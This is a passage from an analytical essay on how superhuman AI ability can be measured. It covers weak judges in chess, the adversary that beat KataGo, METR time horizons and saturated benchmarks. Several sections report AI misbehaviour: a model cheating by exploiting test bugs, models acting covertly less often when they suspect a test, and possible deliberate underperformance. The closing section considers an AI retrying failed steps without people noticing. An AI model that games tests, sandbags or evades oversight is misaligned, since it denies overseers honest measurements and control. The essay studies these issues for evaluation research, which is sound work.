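A simple model shows how this can work. Suppose each position offers two moves, one right and one wrong. One player finds the right move 90 percent of the time, another 80 percent, and the judge only 70 percent. If they all make their mistakes independently, the judge agrees with the first player in

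0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66 percent

of positions, and with the second in 62 percent. So the judge gets the order right, although it makes more mistakes than either of them. But it sees a difference of 4 points where the real one is 10. A perfect judge would typically need about 70 positions from each player to tell the difference from luck, and this judge would need about 780.

The method becomes impractical when both players rarely make mistakes. In the model, if one player finds the right move 99 percent of the time and the other 98 percent, the weak judge needs more than 70,000 positions from each to tell them apart. The judge would agree with even a perfect player only 70 percent of the time, so most of the mistakes it counted against these two would be its own. Guid and Bratko tested their method on human champions, who made plenty of mistakes, so its success there is weak evidence that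 it would work on two superhuman programs.

The assumption that mistakes are independent matters even more, because shared mistakes can reverse a ranking, as Dorner and colleagues proved for AI judges. Capablanca was famous for steering games into simple positions, where both champions and engines make fewer mistakes. Guid and Bratko tried to correct for this by measuring how complicated each position was, but a weak engine's measure of complexity may also be wrong.

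### An amateur beats a superhuman program

Ratings assume that strength can be measured on a single scale, so if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A will beat C even more often. Researchers found an exception in KataGo, which is stronger than the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol.

In *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. It played against fixed copies of KataGo instead of against itself, and when choosing a move it could run KataGo to see how KataGo would reply. The adversary first played weak versions of KataGo and moved up to a stronger one whenever it was winning consistently.

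At first the adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game under scoring rules meant for computers. Some Go players doubted that this was a real weakness, since human players would have scored the game for KataGo. The researchers then programmed KataGo not to pass in such positions and kept training the adversary. It learned to get KataGo to build a large group of stones in a ring, which KataGo treats as almost impossible to capture. The adversary slowly surrounds the ring from outside, and KataGo responds too late to save it.

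| Version of KataGo | Simulated moves per turn | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Top European professional level | none | 100% |
| Superhuman | 4,096 | 96% |
| Strongly superhuman | 10 million | 72% |

The adversary simulated only 600 moves a turn. By the Elo formula, a 96 percent score would put it about 550 points above a superhuman program. But human amateurs beat the adversary without much trouble. Professionals lose to KataGo, KataGo loses to the adversary, and the adversary loses to amateurs, so no set of ratings can describe all three results.

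Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player and one of the researchers, learned the adversary's method by studying its games, then repeatedly beat superhuman versions of KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, without help from a computer. Other amateurs used the method against Fine Art, the program that had given Ke Jie two stones. The adversary itself won 6 percent of its games against Leela Zero, which it had never trained against. Gleave and colleagues think the best human players would struggle to win 1 percent.

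KataGo's record against ordinary opponents showed none of this, because human players rarely create such rings. Suppose a program wins 95 percent of its games and all its losses come from one kind of position. That figure is a fair description of the program if opponents reach the position only by accident, but opponents who can steer towards it may win nearly every time.

Go programmers had seen a cruder version of this in the 1990s. According to computer-go.info, the program HandTalk, given 13 stones, beat two of three strong young players who had each played it only once before. Three years later Jean-loup Gailly, a much weaker amateur, gave it 20 stones and won. He may have played a weaker version, but he had also learned how it played over many games.

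KataGo's developers tried to repair the weakness by training the program on positions from the attacks. Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, from July 2024, reports that a new adversary beat the repaired version 91 percent of the time. Gleave's team then trained KataGo and its attackers against each other for nine rounds, and the last attacker still won 81 percent of its games. The team also built a Go program on a different kind of neural network, in case the old kind gave too little weight to the whole board. An attacker found another method and beat it 78 percent of the time. These results came from a preprint that had not yet been peer-reviewed.

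Gleave now calls such programs "typically superhuman". David Wu, KataGo's creator, says they are superhuman on average but not in the worst cases. A commenter in the forum discussion *At what point is Ai judged to have "superhuman performance"* suggests replacing the single rating with two numbers, the rank of the highest-ranked person the system beats more than 40 percent of the time and the rank of the lowest-ranked person who beats it more than 60 percent of the time. For KataGo, the first would be the rank of the world's best player and the second that of an amateur like Pelrine.

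This is partly encouraging for people facing a stronger AI, since a system far above them may have a weakness they can learn to exploit. But it took a machine to find this one, and the adversary needed hundreds of millions of training steps against copies of KataGo that couldn't learn from their losses. Someone who just played KataGo and lost would have been right to think it much stronger, and would have had no reason to suspect the weakness.

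### What these measurements need

All of these methods need fixed rules and results that everyone accepts. Manheim gives the example of an AI that finds a cancer that no doctor can see on the scan. Doctors marking its answers would count this as an error. Evidence that the AI was right might arrive a year later, if anybody checked which patients had fallen ill.

Testers also need many trials, and must be able to recover from losing. titotal lost dozens of games before he first beat Stockfish with an extra rook, and each took him a few minutes. People who lose a war against an AI at a small handicap can't start again with a larger one. Even in chess, the opponent may change between trials, as Leela did when its operators adjusted it after the first day against Benjamin.

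Finally, results measure the gap only if the stronger side is trying to win. An AI that wanted to be underrated could lose on purpose. Leela had no such goal, and the prize money in Jerusalem gave its human opponents a reason to play seriously.

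## Testing present AI systems

Every chess game has a result that both sides accept, so testers can measure an engine by its wins. A general AI system such as Claude or ChatGPT writes software, proves theorems and gives medical advice. No single contest covers all of this, so testers give it many separate tasks and count how many it completes.

### Tasks in place of opponents

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced one of the best-known measures, the 50 percent time horizon. This is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks and times them. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time.

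The curve is shaped much like Elo's, with tasks in place of opponents. A model with a two-hour horizon should usually complete a ten-minute task and usually fail a 20-hour one.

METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 model at about 110 minutes, and found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that by November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with slightly more than threefold at the earlier rate.

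A horizon is an average, and success can vary widely between tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A tester who happened to pick tasks only from the first or second group would have greatly overestimated or underestimated GPT-5's ability at this length.

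The horizon also depends heavily on the kind of work. METR (2026) reports that horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen, partly because the models see poorly. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. The workers in Kelly and colleagues' trivia experiment expected an AI that was good at one topic to be good at the others, an assumption that would be badly wrong here.

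### Running out of hard tasks

A test reaches its ceiling when strong performers all score near the maximum and it can no longer separate them. METR's tasks came close to this point in March 2026, when METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR put the model's horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95 percent interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR added the model to its public chart in May and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

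Even after METR (2026) enlarged its test set to 228 tasks in January, the set had too few long ones. Only 31 took a person eight hours or more. If those 31 are a random sample of the long tasks METR might have chosen, a model that completes about half of them could have scored about 18 percentage points higher or lower on a different selection.

The same shortage of long tasks had affected METR's test of Claude Opus 4.5 a few months earlier. METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* quotes METR as saying that it didn't believe the upper figure but lacked the long tasks to rule it out. A test with too few long tasks still gives a minimum for a system's ability, as Master's 60 straight wins did.

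AI systems took only a little longer to solve mathematicians' hardest test questions. In July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of Tier 4, the top level of the FrontierMath test run by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent in September 2026 on a corrected set of 43 problems. It then solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

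If a model solved all 43 problems, one could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that its success rate on problems of that difficulty was at least 93 percent, by the calculation used earlier for winning streaks. Nobody could tell from its score how much harder the problems would have to be before it failed.

Testers can write harder tasks, and METR did so in its update of November 2026, which produced the estimate of a working week. But if the horizon keeps growing tenfold a year, tasks ten times as long will be useful for only about another year. Calibrating them also takes a lot of expert time. If five experts each spent 400 hours on one task, the total would be about a year of full-time work for one person.

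Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in METR's report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. A contributor to the forum discussion *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* suggests cheaper methods, such as having AI judges estimate how long a task would take a person. The contributor thinks these methods may let METR tell whether next year's systems give people a tenfold uplift, but not whether the systems' time horizon is over 200 hours.

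### One model, several scores

A language model by itself only produces text. To do a long task, it needs software that lets it run programs, shows it the results and keeps track of what it has done. Elicitation is the work testers do, using tools and prompts, to draw out what a system can do. The same model can get very different scores depending on how well they do it.

METR first tries a new model on a small set of practice tasks. Its staff choose the surrounding software that suits the model best and fix failures unrelated to its ability. They then run the main set of tasks, and afterwards check whether the model was allowed enough text to finish. The process takes at least one or two weeks.

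GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that are all solvable by humans, show how much the test setup can matter. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard software and 99.9 percent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what stays in the model's context.

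The lower score is better for comparing Astra with other models, since they all used the same software, but the higher one is better evidence of what Astra can do. An agent can do at least as much as it has been seen to do, so the best score anyone gets is the closest to the truth, as long as the setup doesn't supply the answers. The higher score also suggests caution about every other test on which nobody has tried as hard. A tester with only the standard software would have greatly underrated Astra, and couldn't have known this from the score of 62.7 percent.

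Testers also have to decide what counts as success. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same software. By cheating, METR means that a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods the task forbids. The estimated horizon depends almost entirely on what one does with those attempts:

| How METR treated cheating | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent interval |
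|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not given |

The largest estimate is about 24 times the smallest. At the current doubling rate, that is about 16 months of progress.

If a test is meant to show whether an AI can write working software, cheating should count as failure. How to score cheating is less obvious when the concern is a conflict with an AI, because finding and exploiting a flaw in the rules is also an ability. But a model that passes a 20-hour task by cheating hasn't shown that it could do 20 hours of work, so counting the attempt as an ordinary success would overrate the model.

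METR didn't consider any of the three numbers robust. It relied on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, and concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. So METR could still roughly estimate the model's capability when its main measurement had failed, although it needed the developer's help.

Small choices in the analysis also matter more when a test nears its ceiling. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model, which lowered its estimates of recent models' time horizons by up to 20 percent but changed those for earlier models less.

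### Underrated on tests, overrated at work

People who forecast how AI systems will do on tests have often guessed too low. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that two models had done substantially better on hacking tasks than the trends in earlier systems' results predicted. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute wrote that recent test results suggest the median expert in its regular surveys is substantially underestimating progress.

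Professional testers have also underestimated AI systems. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher wrote in March 2026 that it was no longer very plausible that AI systems would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks at the end of the year. Systems had already written a web browser and a C compiler from precise instructions, work that would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but better than the systems' measured time horizons suggested.

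A disagreement about Anthropic shows how far apart informed guesses can be. Anthropic has promised to have certain safeguards in place by the time AI lets it make two years of progress in one. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company reported in August 2026 that it didn't believe its models had reached that point. METR's staff then spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data. They estimated that in October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

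The blogger Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic employees estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. If they meant the company as a whole, their estimate was too high rather than too low. METR gave it very little weight, because people had answered with little thought and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

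Outsiders had good reason to guess low. According to Zvi, someone who looked only at Anthropic's released models could argue that, apart from one jump, the pace of progress hadn't changed. The acceleration is clear only when one includes the results of unreleased models. The Go professionals had the same problem in 2016, when they studied a version of AlphaGo that was already out of date.

METR's figure may be too high, because it comes from tasks that are easy to check and the earlier period METR used for comparison may have been unusually slow. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't examine the reasoning closely. It also says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Even people with weeks of access to the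 company's records were therefore unsure how fast its models were improving.

Good test scores have also led people to expect too much. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on METR's chart dramatically overestimate the length of the research tasks that AI can do at an 80 percent success rate inside OpenAI and Google. The gap widened from June to October 2026, as the length of the real tasks AI could do at OpenAI grew far more slowly than forecast.

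Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has released less, so the gap could be smaller for Anthropic's models. But OpenAI agrees with him about its own models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a November post in which OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original tasks.

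The difference probably comes from the tasks. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can grade, whereas real work often depends on earlier conversations and on knowing what a colleague wants. METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when all of their work is graded instead of only what an automatic test can check. The people METR times are also new to the task, so a "two-hour task" may take less than two hours for someone who already knows the project.

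So forecasters may have underestimated how high AI systems would score, while people who read the scores overestimated the systems. Someone who made both mistakes might have ended up with a fairly accurate idea of how useful AI would be at work, because the errors partly cancel.

### Answers people can check, and answers they can't

Mathematics is the subject where people can most easily confirm work far beyond their own ability. Lean is a computer language for writing proofs in steps so small that a program can check each one. In November 2026, Zvi's *AI #196* reported that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture with consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. The Lean version was 17.4 million lines long, and Anthropic then used Claude to shorten it to 76,000.

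A person who read a line every five seconds, 40 hours a week, would need almost 12 years to read the long version and under three weeks for the short one. People can trust the result without reading either version if they know that the checking program works, that the proof adds no unproved assumptions, and that the statement it proves is the Riemann Hypothesis. Zvi had earlier called the proof "claimed", and these are the points on which such a claim could fail.

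If the proof is correct, it sets a high minimum for what Claude can do in mathematics with a human collaborator. It doesn't show how much of the work Claude did, or how much harder a problem Claude could have solved.

In other subjects, people can't check the steps but can count the outcomes. Manheim considers self-driving cars superhumanly safe already, because they have fewer accidents than human drivers. But he doubts we would notice if they were vastly better. Accident figures probably don't separate cars that avoid collisions caused by other drivers from cars that don't. Since the cars also keep to the speed limit, nobody learns whether they would still be safer than human drivers if they drove much faster.

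Medical treatment is even harder to test. Suppose an AI recommends a drug that doctors consider dangerous for the patient, but that is actually the best choice. The doctors would mark the recommendation as an error and refuse to prescribe the drug, so there would be no outcome to check. By contrast, if an AI detects a cancer that doctors missed, the patient's later illness may show that it was right. A clinical trial of the drug could settle the question, but someone would first have to approve giving patients a drug that experts think will harm them. Strategic advice has the same problem, and a government usually can't run a trial of it.

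METR has begun to test models on work that has no simple right answer. For its November update, it asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are now what METR calls "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago.

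It seems unlikely that METR's staff have so far rejected a brilliant design because they didn't see its merit. Their ratings have risen as the models have improved, as one would expect if the staff are judging work below their own level. If models ever design better tests than the staff can, their ratings will become much harder to interpret.

People can sometimes find errors without knowing the right answer, by checking whether several answers are consistent with each other. Suppose a model gives each of two rival candidates a 60 percent chance of winning the same election. The true chances can't add up to more than 100 percent, so the two forecasts together are at least 20 points too high, whoever wins.

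Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tested AI systems for inconsistencies in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. They found that a superhuman chess engine gave different evaluations to equivalent positions. GPT-4 predicted that some sports records would get worse over time, which is impossible. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers had added a crime to his criminal history.

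The chess engine would still have beaten any human, so inconsistency proves that a system makes errors but not that it is weak. Consistency proves even less, since a system can be consistently wrong, but it can still be a useful clue. A follow-up by Paleka and colleagues, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), measured how much a trader could be sure of winning by betting against a model's contradictory forecasts. Models that would have lost less to such a trader tended to forecast more accurately. The researchers could compute this measure without waiting for the events. But they found the link between consistency and accuracy in models whose accuracy they could eventually check, and it might not hold for a system far better than any person.

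### Models that recognise a test

A test score is a good guide to a model's ability only if the model performs as well as it can. Some models can now detect when they are being tested, which can change their behavior.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, trained o3 not to act covertly, for instance by secretly breaking rules or withholding information. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that the situation might be a test, and they acted covertly less often when they believed it was. The training may therefore have worked less well outside the tests than the 0.4 percent suggests.

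That figure is more than a year old and is a poor guide to newer models, but the problem behind it remains. In June 2026, METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, says the model showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra had. Zvi points out in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware of evaluations, sometimes without mentioning it.

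These findings are about how models behave, not how much they can do. They matter for measuring ability because a model that recognises a test could also fail it on purpose, if it had one of the reasons to hide its strength discussed earlier. Testers rely on failures to find the limit of a model's ability, and deliberate failures would not show that limit.

GPT-6.2 Astra's scores on some biology tests fell slightly. Zvi wonders whether the model underperformed deliberately, though he says he worries more about such behaviour in general than about these scores. A small drop could easily have another cause. None of these reports shows a present model concealing a large ability.

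METR finds some of GPT-5.6 Sol's bad behaviour reassuring, because the model cheated fairly openly and OpenAI caught it, which suggests that OpenAI would also catch something worse. METR might worry more if a later model seemed to behave much better, because that model could have learned to avoid detection rather than become honest. METR says that ordinary pre-release tests can't determine which has happened, and that finding out would take deep access to the company's internal systems.

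### Separate tasks and conflict with humans

Even a perfect set of these tests would measure only how well a system does separate tasks. METR's tasks don't include opponents who try to stop the system. In a conflict, people would change passwords, cut off electricity, lay traps and learn from their mistakes. The outcome would also depend on things outside the system, such as how much computing power it controlled, how many copies of it were running, and whether other AI systems were helping the humans.

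People who say how a conflict between humans and a superhuman AI would end are making forecasts. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, expects that systems that might emerge if AI sped up its own development could "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict". She may be right, but her reasoning depends on abilities that no one has tested, such as inventing new weapons quickly, and Mother Jones notes that many premises of arguments like this remain contested.

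Tests of hacking come closer to measuring strength in a conflict, because security is a contest between attackers and defenders. A high score shows that a system has one ability that would help it in a conflict. Estimating its chance of winning would also require knowing how much hacking would matter compared with everything else, and there has never been a conflict between humans and an AI from which to learn this.

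Reliability also matters more in a conflict. Suppose a plan has 20 steps and fails if any step fails. A system that succeeds at each step 80 percent of the time completes the plan about 1 percent of the time, while one that succeeds 99 percent of the time completes it 82 percent of the time. METR publishes time horizons for 50 and 80 percent success but not for 99 percent, because measuring that would require many more tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. A system that can retry a failed step without anyone noticing doesn't need such reliability. If the 80 percent system had three attempts at each step, and its failures were independent, it would complete the plan about 85 percent of the time. Its strength would then depend largely on whether people noticed the first failed attempt and stopped it from trying again.
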